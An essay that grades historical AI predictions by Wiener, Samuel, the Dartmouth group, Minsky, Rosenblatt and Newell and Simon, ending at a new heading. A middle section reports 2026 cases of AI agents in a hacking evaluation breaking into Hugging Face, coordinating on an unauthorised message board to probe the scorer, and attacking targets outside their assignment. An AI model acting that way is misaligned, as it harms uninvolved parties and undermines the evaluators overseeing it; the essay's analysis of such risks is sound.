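Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine time. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter. Samuel didn't tell it how much each factor mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. Wiener conceded that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the program again after some practice. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's habits, he should never have had trouble beating it.

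A surprising move in checkers does no harm, but surprising behavior becomes dangerous when the machine is also fast. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did, but thought they could still be working it out long after the machine had finished. They would then be too late to intervene, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. People could lose control in this way even if their machines were no more intelligent than they were.

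An off switch does not solve the problem, because someone may be able to stop a machine and not know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but the patient falls for lack of signals about where the limbs are. He imagined a bottle factory run for maximum output, whose owner went bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

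So if people can't interfere once the machine is running, they have to check beforehand that, in Wiener's words, "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

### The monkey's paw

Wiener explained the danger with a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple acquire a dried monkey's paw that grants wishes, and they wish for £200. Machinery at the factory where their son works kills him, and a man from the company comes to offer them £200 in sympathy. They wish for their son back, but when something knocks at the door, they use the last wish to send it away.

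The monkey's paw is dangerous because it does exactly what its owners ask. Wiener's worst case was a machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from games because enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game left out national survival, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win even though the country was destroyed.

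Wiener (1950) had already used the story in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. There he wrote that a machine that can't learn is literal-minded, like the paw, while one that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle and is in no way obliged to make the decisions we would have made. By the time of *God and Golem*, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. A machine that perfectly pursues a badly chosen goal fails differently from one that learns to pursue something nobody chose, and stating the goal more carefully would prevent only the first failure.

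Wiener thought "failsafe" devices were useful but insufficient, because an engineer can only design one for a danger that somebody has already recognised. He preferred to keep people involved while the machine was working, so that they could compare its progress with what they wanted. Machine translation was his example of a task with no simple rule for success. He doubted that linguists would produce adequate rules in the foreseeable future, and suggested that an expert translator should correct a learning machine as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. This was quite a good guess about method, since developers now use human judgments in training language models, though mostly as a supplement to learning from text.

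### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960. In his central passage, abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

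Samuel held to this view for the rest of his career. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he drafted on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified.

But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The monkey's paw has no wishes of its own, and the bottle factory follows its owner's instruction to the letter. Even the "subsidiary intentions" are a problem for Samuel, because a machine told to make as many bottles as possible could form the subsidiary intention of buying up all the glass in the region, which follows from the order but may still horrify the owner. Samuel's reply works better against Wiener's more dramatic passages, where Wiener compared machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate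 their Roman masters and said that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer.

The two men also agreed more than their tone suggests. Samuel quoted with approval a remark from Wiener's 1952 paper that the dangers of the machine were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He objected to people blaming computers for human failings. Wiener mostly blamed people too, and directed much of his anger at "gadget worshipers" who wanted to hand responsibility for their decisions to a machine.

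### Machines that go after the score

For decades this was hard to test, because few machines had enough freedom to surprise anyone outside a game. That is no longer true.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to METR to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

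This is close to what Wiener described. The testers wanted to measure a skill under controlled conditions, and built a scorer to represent what they wanted. The agents then focused on the scorer itself, and harmed a company that had no part in the test. METR inferred the motive from a short investigation, so its account shouldn't carry too much weight, but whatever the motive was, the agents did something their makers did not want.

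The dates also fit Wiener's comparison with ataxia. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Three days is long enough for a person to intervene, so the case supports Wiener's point about missing information better than his point about speed.

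A score can also mislead the people who rely on it. In a June 2026 post, METR warned that its figures for how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete were not robust.

The UK's AI Security Institute has produced more systematic evidence. It tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from a simulation without the usual safeguards, and they don't show why the models did it. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Samuel's claim that a machine can't do such things until someone has instructed it how to proceed.

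Samuel was right that such behaviour needs no independent will, and that people remain responsible for it, since people trained these agents, set the tests and failed to contain them. But he was wrong that a machine's apparent intentions must follow from rules its programmer specified, because nobody writes such rules for a modern language model.

Wiener also claimed too much. He wrote that disastrous results are to be expected wherever people work with an agency foreign to them, and that results will be unsatisfactory whenever they haven't fully communicated their purpose. Yet millions of people get satisfactory answers from chatbots every day without completely specifying what they want. The weaker claim, that a capable machine with an imperfect goal will sometimes do serious damage before anyone stops it, has held up well.

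### Worse than the 1930s

Wiener's forecast about jobs was much more specific. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. He thought it "perfectly clear" that this would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the thirties seem "a pleasant joke". He expected demand for purely repetitive factory labour to stop abruptly and permanently. He thought white-collar workers whose jobs required only low-level judgment would be vulnerable too, but that corner groceries and garages would be safe.

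He also gave dates, which people often overlook when they discuss the forecast. Afflictor, a blog, reprints a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* story of 18 August 1950 in which Wiener estimated that the new tools would take "10 or 20 years to come into their own". He thought a war with Russia would cut this to less than five. In a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, he similarly guessed that a critical situation was bound to arise "under any condition" in some ten to twenty years (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that he gave managers the same warning and that people had often dismissed him as an alarmist.

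The newspaper story says the depression would come if the nation misused the machines, so it might be avoided. Wiener was less pessimistic in the revised edition of the book, because two large meetings with business managers had persuaded him that many of them understood the danger. But he kept the sentence about the pleasant joke. He later seemed to think that events were proving him right. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, his best-known book, he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of "have risen well above the horizon", and by August 1963 he was calling unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

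### What happened to employment

Unemployment was a real worry when he wrote that. In the mid-1960s, The New York Review of Books noted that the American rate had just fallen below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957, and that a group of writers blamed automation for keeping it high. But unemployment was far lower than in the 1930s. The online retrospective *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts the Depression rate at 20 per cent and, reading from a chart, gives rates of about 6 per cent in Wiener's day and about 7 per cent in later decades. A forecast that unemployment would stay about the same would have been much more accurate than his.

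Automation did put people out of work. The same retrospective quotes an estimate that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. One commenter there objects that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and notes that the share of American men in the labour force fell from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent. The author replies that men now study for longer and live longer, and that far more women have jobs. Some of the decline may still be due to machines, but it was gradual, whereas Wiener expected a crash.

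One mistake was about technology. Wiener expected machines to take over factory work before information work. As Samuel explained in 1981, Wiener and most people in the early 1950s didn't appreciate how hard it would be to connect computers to the physical world. Even menial factory work depends on vision, which turned out to be very difficult to reproduce, and the fully automatic factory still hadn't arrived. Meanwhile computers had gone much further with information than Wiener expected. In his 1952 paper he denied that machines would soon translate, turn speech into writing, and do the work of file clerks without human help.

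He probably also misjudged the economics. The retrospective repeats a simple example in which a hot dog takes 2 units of labour, a bun takes 1, and the economy has 30 units in total.

Before automation: 10 hot dogs × 2 + 10 buns × 1 = 30

After a hot dog needs only 1 unit: 15 hot dogs × 1 + 15 buns × 1 = 30

Everyone still has work, and there is more to eat. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* says that economists became confident in this kind of reasoning partly because the fears of the 1950s didn't come true. However, the example assumes that displaced workers have something else to do that a machine can't do more cheaply, which would no longer be true if machines took over making the buns as well.

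Some of Wiener's defenders say that this is what he had in mind, and that nobody can call him wrong until machines have replaced ordinary human judgment. That seems fair if we treat his claim as conditional. But he also forecast that the condition would be met in "10 or 20 years", and that was wrong. Nor can his defenders say that the country heeded his warning, since his attempts to interest union leaders led to no coordinated plan.

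Evidence from 2026 gives the conditional claim a little support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This large gap is consistent with Wiener's view that white-collar jobs would not be safe, but it concerns one group of workers, and they did not find widespread displacement. Even if the gap grows into a general crisis, that crisis will have come more than fifty years after Wiener's deadline.

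### The grades

Freethink concludes that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true". That is correct for the unemployment he expected by about 1970, but Freethink also includes his warning that machines will do what we ask instead of what we ought to ask. The warning only required him to understand what follows from giving a capable machine an imperfect goal. To forecast unemployment, he also had to know how fast engineers would solve problems that nobody yet understood, and how employers and workers would respond. He was about equally confident in both predictions, although he knew a great deal about control systems and much less about labour markets.

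| Heading | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Partly right | Learning machines do surprise and outperform their makers. He thought a human expert would always have to supervise machine translation, which was too cautious. |
| Route | Partly right | He preferred learning to hand-written rules for translation, and saw a role for human correction. He didn't foresee how much machines would learn from text alone. |
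| Order | Wrong | He expected automatic factories before machines that handle language and records. |
| Date | Wrong | The new tools did not transform employment within 10 or 20 years. He attributed another estimate, master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, to his friends, so it doesn't count for or against him. |
| Consequences | Partly right | Machines have pursued unintended goals and caused damage before anyone stopped them. Unemployment worse than the 1930s did not come. His fear of a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons is still open. |

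## The Dartmouth group, Minsky and Rosenblatt, 1955 to 1970: a plan, a disputed quotation and two rival routes

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics, because he didn't want to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. Over the next fifteen years, McCarthy's circle made some of the field's most quoted forecasts, and its members came to disagree with Frank Rosenblatt about how to build an intelligent machine.

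### A summer's work

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They forecast that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems if it worked together for a summer.

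The proposal lists seven topics:

- Automatic computers. Existing machines might be too slow and small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
- Language. Much of human thought might consist of manipulating words according to rules.
- Neuron nets. How should one arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts?
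- The size of a calculation. Trying every possible answer in turn is inefficient, so researchers need a way to measure how much work a problem takes.
- Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself.
- Abstractions. Machines need methods for forming them from sensory and other data.
- Randomness and creativity. Creative thinking might be competent thinking plus some randomness, guided by intuition.

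This has held up well as a research agenda, and today's chatbots do choose their words with some controlled randomness. But listing a topic is not forecasting how it will turn out, and the four men admitted that nobody had precisely formulated the idea about language or worked out any examples.

The first topic does include a forecast, which was wrong. The IBM 701, which Nathaniel Rochester helped design, had 73,728 bits of memory, according to Armstrong and colleagues. The language model LLaMa-3.1-405B contains about 5.5 million times as many learned numbers as the 701 had bits. Better programming could hardly have made up that difference.

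The 1956 summer workshop didn't go as planned. Only three people stayed throughout, and the daily sessions drew between three and about eight. The most impressive program discussed was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. But as *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM recounts, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had worked it out on paper about six months before they arrived, so it wasn't a product of the workshop.

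The Dartmouth proposal said only that the group could make a significant advance on at least one of the tasks in a summer, not that anyone would finish them. Armstrong and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they call its predictions "very wrong" on the grounds that all the tasks were much harder than it claimed. Machines also now use language fluently, so at least one of the tasks is finished.

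The weaker forecast still seems to have failed. "Significant" has no clear threshold, so the best available judge is probably McCarthy, who said in 2006 that the workshop hadn't lived up to his expectations. Attendance was poor, but he said the main reason was the difficulty of AI.

### What the credentials were worth

In 1955 it would have been hard to find four better-qualified people. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Rochester managed information research at IBM, Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and McCarthy had worked on the theory of computation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the four were confident because, in their experience, simple models of complicated problems gave useful results. Computers already did calculations that only very skilled people could do, so there was no obvious reason to think parsing an English sentence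 would be harder.

A critic at the time could have replied that the early successes might have been the easy ones. The 701 was also so much simpler than a brain that anyone who expected it to think had to assume most of the brain's processing was wasted. But Armstrong and colleagues think a neutral observer would have trusted the Dartmouth group over an outsider such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 criticisms of AI turned out to be much more accurate.

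Outsiders aren't necessarily better forecasters, since most of them are wrong too. The four had real expertise, but in a different task from the one they were forecasting. A programmer soon finds out whether a program works, but nobody in 1955 had made a machine use language, so nobody knew from experience how long that would take.

A reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, an earlier online version of the analysis by Armstrong and his co-authors, pointed out that the proposal is more like an estimate for an ambitious scientific or industrial project than a long-range forecast, because it gave a scope, a team size and a schedule. People often adjust such estimates to fit the deadline and the budget. An observer who knew nothing about computers could therefore have asked how often small teams make breakthroughs on schedule, and would probably have been more sceptical than one who looked only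 at the names on the proposal.

### Minsky in his own words

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, Open Philanthropy's review of past AI forecasts). He died in 2016, before any machine had done this, but his forecast can't be shown to be wrong because he said only that machines "may" surpass us.

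In a panel discussion that year, Minsky also said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He was more willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky repeated the Dartmouth proposal's mistake of thinking that the machines were nearly good enough and only the programs were missing.

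Minsky made a much clearer forecast in 1967. He listed what programs could already do, including playing games, learning to play them, doing non-numerical mathematics and handling some ordinary language. He then wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

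If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Machines were still failing Turing's test years later, so Minsky was wrong about the date, even if we allow him another decade. His claim about what machines would eventually do looks much better now, though people will disagree about how many compartments of intellect are still beyond them.

Some well-informed people made more cautious forecasts. At the same 1961 discussion, Shannon said that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for computers. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser finds these expectations reasonable in hindsight. But Shannon is also on Mitchell's list of overconfident forecasters, so someone could make him look cautious or reckless by choosing different quotations.

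### "From three to eight years"

Critics more often quote a forecast that Minsky said he never made. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly said, "give us 15 years".

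The longest of these deadlines passed in 1985, so the forecast was badly wrong, but it may not have been Minsky's. Muehlhauser collected the evidence from histories of the field. According to one historian, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and put out a letter denouncing the article. Another says he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

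Minsky had an obvious motive to disown a failed forecast, but he objected before it had failed, and others objected too. Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, said Darrach described things he had never seen. The team was changing computers throughout the visit and never gave him a demonstration. Raphael also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Some of the errors are obvious from the article itself. Darrach spells the robot's name "Shaky", though its makers called it Shakey, and he calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He reports that the robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, and that with the right equipment it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. But one historian says the robot could barely navigate straight corridors.

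The article also makes the quotation look odd. Darrach reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Someone working on that problem in late 1970 seems unlikely to have expected a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1973, although the account of the nursery rhyme work comes from the same unreliable reporter.

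So it would be unfair to judge Minsky on the quotation. His record on dates is still poor without it, because he published the 1967 forecast himself. Darrach also quotes Minsky as warning that people might never regain control from computers, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Anyone who rejects the "three to eight years" as an invention can't then cite that warning as evidence of foresight, since both rest on Darrach's word.

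Minsky's account of his own beliefs is also questionable. In the 1997 interview he said he had agreed with McCarthy that, with really hard work, an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. That is hard to reconcile with being "convinced" in 1967 that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. He may have changed his mind by 1970, or he may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

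### Five to 500 years

The earliest version of McCarthy's line that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977. McCarthy said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He thought it would take "five to 500 years".

A range this wide can still be wrong. The forecast would have failed if human-level machine intelligence had arrived before 1982, and it will fail if there is still none in 2477. It didn't arrive before 1982, so the forecast is still open, and nobody alive today is likely to live until 2477.

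The larger problem is that McCarthy didn't say how likely the different parts of the range were. Suppose he was certain that the answer lay somewhere within it. The chance of success within 50 years, by 2027, then depends on how one spreads the probability:

Every year equally likely: (50 − 5) ÷ (500 − 5) ≈ 9%

5 to 50 years as likely as 50 to 500: 50%

A government deciding what to fund would act very differently on these two numbers, and McCarthy's words are compatible with both.

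McCarthy's range was still useful, because anyone who accepted it would have had to reject a confident forecast of eight years. The chance of success within the first eight years is under 1 per cent if we spread the probability evenly over the years, and about 10 per cent if we make equal *proportional* stretches of time equally likely, as in the second line above.

But he may have learned this caution from failure. The roboticist Hans Moravec says that McCarthy founded his Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Without an earlier source, the wide range can't count as an example of the pioneers' caution in the 1950s and 1960s.

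### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that learned to recognise things. His perceptron was an early neural network, a system of many simple units whose connection strengths are learned from data. The Mark I version had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

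In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) explained how the perceptron worked. Sensors connect at random to "association units", which send signals to a response unit. The simplest version has two sets of association units. One pushes the response towards 1 and the other towards 0, and the set with the stronger total signal wins. Every active unit gains strength, but those in the winning set gain it faster. To train the machine, an experimenter shows it squares while forcing the response 1, and circles while forcing the response 0. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as the earlier squares did, so the machine tends to give the response 1.

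Rosenblatt calculated that the machine, with 100 association units in each set and trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, should be right 92 per cent of the time on shapes it had seen and 85 per cent on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would converge to 88.7 per cent, and more units would bring them closer to 100. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 had confirmed the main predictions.

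His article opened by announcing the imminent birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". But Rosenblatt had found that his first type of perceptron, if left alone, ended up giving the same response to everything. He proposed to fix this by letting the units' strength decay over time, and he had a theorem that such a machine would form meaningful classes by itself. His boldest claim rested mainly on this mathematical argument, because the simulation program for the new version had only just started running and a working model was up to a year away.

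He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. The next stage might be a machine that listened to one language and produced another, perhaps with an ordinary computer helping with grammar. Perceptrons might also prepare abstracts for scientists, help to land aircraft, and travel as robot passengers on space missions. He said that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that practical applications would not come soon, and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

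The *New York Times* went further in the report that Mitchell quotes, writing that the Navy, which was funding the work, expected a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt's article doesn't mention walking, reproduction or consciousness, and the newspaper omitted his caveats from that sentence. He may have said more to reporters than he wrote. But the exaggeration didn't begin with the press, because his laboratory's magazine introduced the perceptron as a machine that responds "like the human mind".

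### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules. In 1969 he and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's simpler machines could not do.

One of their examples was parity, which means telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even. With just two points, the machine should respond when exactly one is lit. Suppose that each association unit sees only one point, that the two units send signals of strength *a* and *b*, and that the machine responds when the total is above a threshold *t*. It then needs to satisfy four conditions:

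Neither point lit, no response: 0 ≤ *t*

Only the first lit, response: *a* > *t*

Only the second lit, response: *b* > *t*

Both lit, no response: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

The second and third conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so the right strengths don't exist and no amount of training can find them.

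An association unit connected to both points would solve the problem, but this becomes impractical for larger images. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one unit is connected to every point (all 400 on the Mark I). They also showed that perceptrons whose units each connect to a limited number of points can't generally determine whether a figure is in one piece or several.

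These proofs are correct for machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. A network with adjustable middle layers can compute parity, because the units in those layers can learn to detect useful combinations of inputs. In 1969 nobody had a good, widely known method for training those layers. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgment was that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and they invited other researchers to confirm or reject this.

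Other researchers eventually rejected the conjecture. In the 1980s they popularised back-propagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the connections in every layer, and today's systems are networks with many layers. The conjecture was a wrong forecast about which route would work, not a mistake in the proofs.

Many people treated the proof and the conjecture as one result. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how this happened. In the official history, Minsky and Papert had shown that the approach was hopeless, so researchers had to abandon it. Olazaran argues that this version became accepted because symbolic AI was becoming an institution and its researchers needed to justify their claim on resources, and that people rewrote the history after neural networks revived.

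Papert (1988) mocked the later version of the story as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and modelled on the brain, the other artificial. He had a stake in the matter because he was part of the story. But *Perceptrons* probably wasn't the only cause of the decline in neural-network research. According to an analysis cited in *Communications of the ACM*, this research was more prominent than symbolic work into the early 1960s but much less cited in the 1970s and 1980s, so the balance may have started to shift before the book appeared in 1969.

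The magazine also says that "AI" now refers almost exclusively to neural networks, which it calls a profound break with earlier approaches. This makes it hard to argue that the pioneers were right about nearly everything. If Rosenblatt was right that learned connections would lead to machines that understand speech and translate, then Minsky was wrong to expect so little from them. The Dartmouth proposal doesn't show that the group favoured the right approach, because it listed both neuron nets and rules for manipulating words.

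Rosenblatt didn't get the whole method right either. He expected special hardware and thought no digital computer could approach a perceptron's speed and flexibility, but modern networks run on digital chips. His rule of strengthening whichever units are active is quite different from back-propagation. He also thought an ordinary computer might have to handle grammar, which networks now learn from text.

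Shannon described the route AI eventually took rather well in 1961, when he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which no single component has an easily described function. He was also more accurate about timing than Rosenblatt or Minsky. In 1963 he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from neural networks within "the next decade or two" unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

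### The grades

| Heading | Dartmouth proposal | Minsky | Rosenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Right for language; still open for "every" feature of intelligence. | Still open. Machines have entered many compartments of intellect, but perhaps not nearly all. | Right about neural networks, which now read, translate and write abstracts. Wrong about how much his own perceptron could do. |
| Route | Partly right. It included neuron nets, but treated computer capacity as a lesser obstacle. | Wrong. He expected networks with many layers to lead nowhere. | Partly right. Learned connections worked, but with a different learning rule and on digital computers. |
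| Order | No claim. | No claim. | Right, on a modest claim: reading and spoken commands came before good spoken translation. |
| Date | Wrong. McCarthy conceded that the summer fell short. | Wrong. The generation he allowed in 1967 ended in the 1990s. The Life quotation doesn't count. | Wrong about the machine whose birth he announced as imminent; too vague to grade on applications. |
| Consequences | No claim. | No claim that is reliably his, since the warnings come from Life. | No claim. He listed uses, but not their effects on people. |

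## Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, 1957 to 1965: four predictions with a ten-year deadline

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed the most impressive program discussed at the Dartmouth workshop. A little over a year later, they told a dinner audience what they expected computers to achieve by 1967.

The dinner was the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon gave the speech, but in the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the two men describe it as joint work and cite the verse in Genesis where the voice is Jacob's but the hands are Esau's. Their audience used mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon told them that these methods had made little headway with the problems executives mostly face, where the goal is vague or nobody knows how to calculate the answer. He thought computers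 were beginning to solve such problems too, and predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or else "of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

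Conversable Economist reprints the fourth prediction only as far as "qualitative statements", leaving out the last few words. Almost any psychological theory consists of qualitative statements, so the shortened prediction could hardly fail.

### What the Logic Theorist had done

Newell and Simon were confident largely because of the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A proof is a chain of permitted steps from the axioms, and there are far too many possible chains for a program to try them all. The Logic Theorist chose among them using heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, explains that one of these was to compare the present state with the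 goal and pick steps that reduced the difference. Newell had become fascinated by heuristics as a student of the mathematician George Pólya, according to *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992).

In the first test of the Logic Theorist, Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acted out one part of the program, without a computer. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he had built a machine that could think, as Stewart (1994) recounts in *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for Omni magazine. When Russell heard about the program, he replied that he and Whitehead could have saved ten years of their lives if they had known earlier. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper that named the Logic Theorist as a co-author.

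Ten years looked reasonable because computers could already do a little of everything on the list. Several programs could play basic chess. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, though not new ones. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Newell and Simon were also using the Logic Theorist as a psychological theory, to predict how people would behave when solving the same problems.

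But Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", and none of them showed how long it takes to turn a weak program into a strong one. The mathematician Richard Bellman later compared AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

Bellman objected at the time, too, in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He began by mockingly advising would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions." He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining the terms. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They said they hadn't explained the terms because "we meant by them exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

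### Chess: forty years instead of ten

Simon later explained the difficulty of chess with some arithmetic. If each player has about 20 possible moves, then looking ahead by a move, a reply and another move gives:

20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 positions

A person can't search all the possible moves and replies in a chess game. Simon believed that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, because they recognise which ones matter, and he and Newell wanted a computer to play the same way. Their chess program once lost to a ten-year-old. In the 1960s Simon and George Baylor wrote a better one, MATER, which found most of the brilliant checkmating combinations in chess books without looking at more than 100 choices. But it only handled positions where a checkmate was near.

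By the deadline in 1967, the leading chess program was Richard Greenblatt's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was good enough to encourage Hans Berliner, a strong chess player then working at IBM, to write his own. There is little evidence of how well programs played, but AGIRecord, an anonymous list of failed AI forecasts, rates the best programs of 1968 well below master level. The prediction made an exception in case the rules barred computers, but it fails even with that exception, because a program of that strength would have had no chance at the title.

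Berliner had laughed at the prediction when he first heard it. He had read the articles about Newell and Simon's program, which had never played a tournament game, and saw nothing close to even master-level play. His recollections, which appear in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, are the nearest thing to a comparison forecast from someone who knew the game well. However, he wrote them decades later and doesn't say what date he would have predicted.

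In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, so the prediction took 40 years to come true instead of 10. In an online discussion that October, Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, questioned even that date, arguing that Deep Blue would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the championship because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. The objection was fair in 1997, but it matters little now that computers are stronger than any human player.

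Simon made a second, more accurate forecast that people rarely mention. In the 1994 interview he said of the chess prediction, "It'll take 40 years, not 10." Forty years from 1957 is 1997, the year the prediction came true. This forecast was much easier than the first, because by 1994 he was looking only three years ahead and computers already played very well.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon predicted that a computer would win at chess, but not how. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and one of its programmers, Joe Hoane, told a journalist that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". John McCarthy was disappointed that computing power had mattered more than understanding of the game, according to Communications of the ACM. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's conclusion is slightly unfair to Simon, because Deep Blue also used alpha-beta pruning, a way of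 skipping moves that can't affect the choice, which he and Newell were among the first to invent. But nobody built the human-like player they wanted. AlphaZero, which Google built in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself.

### An important new theorem

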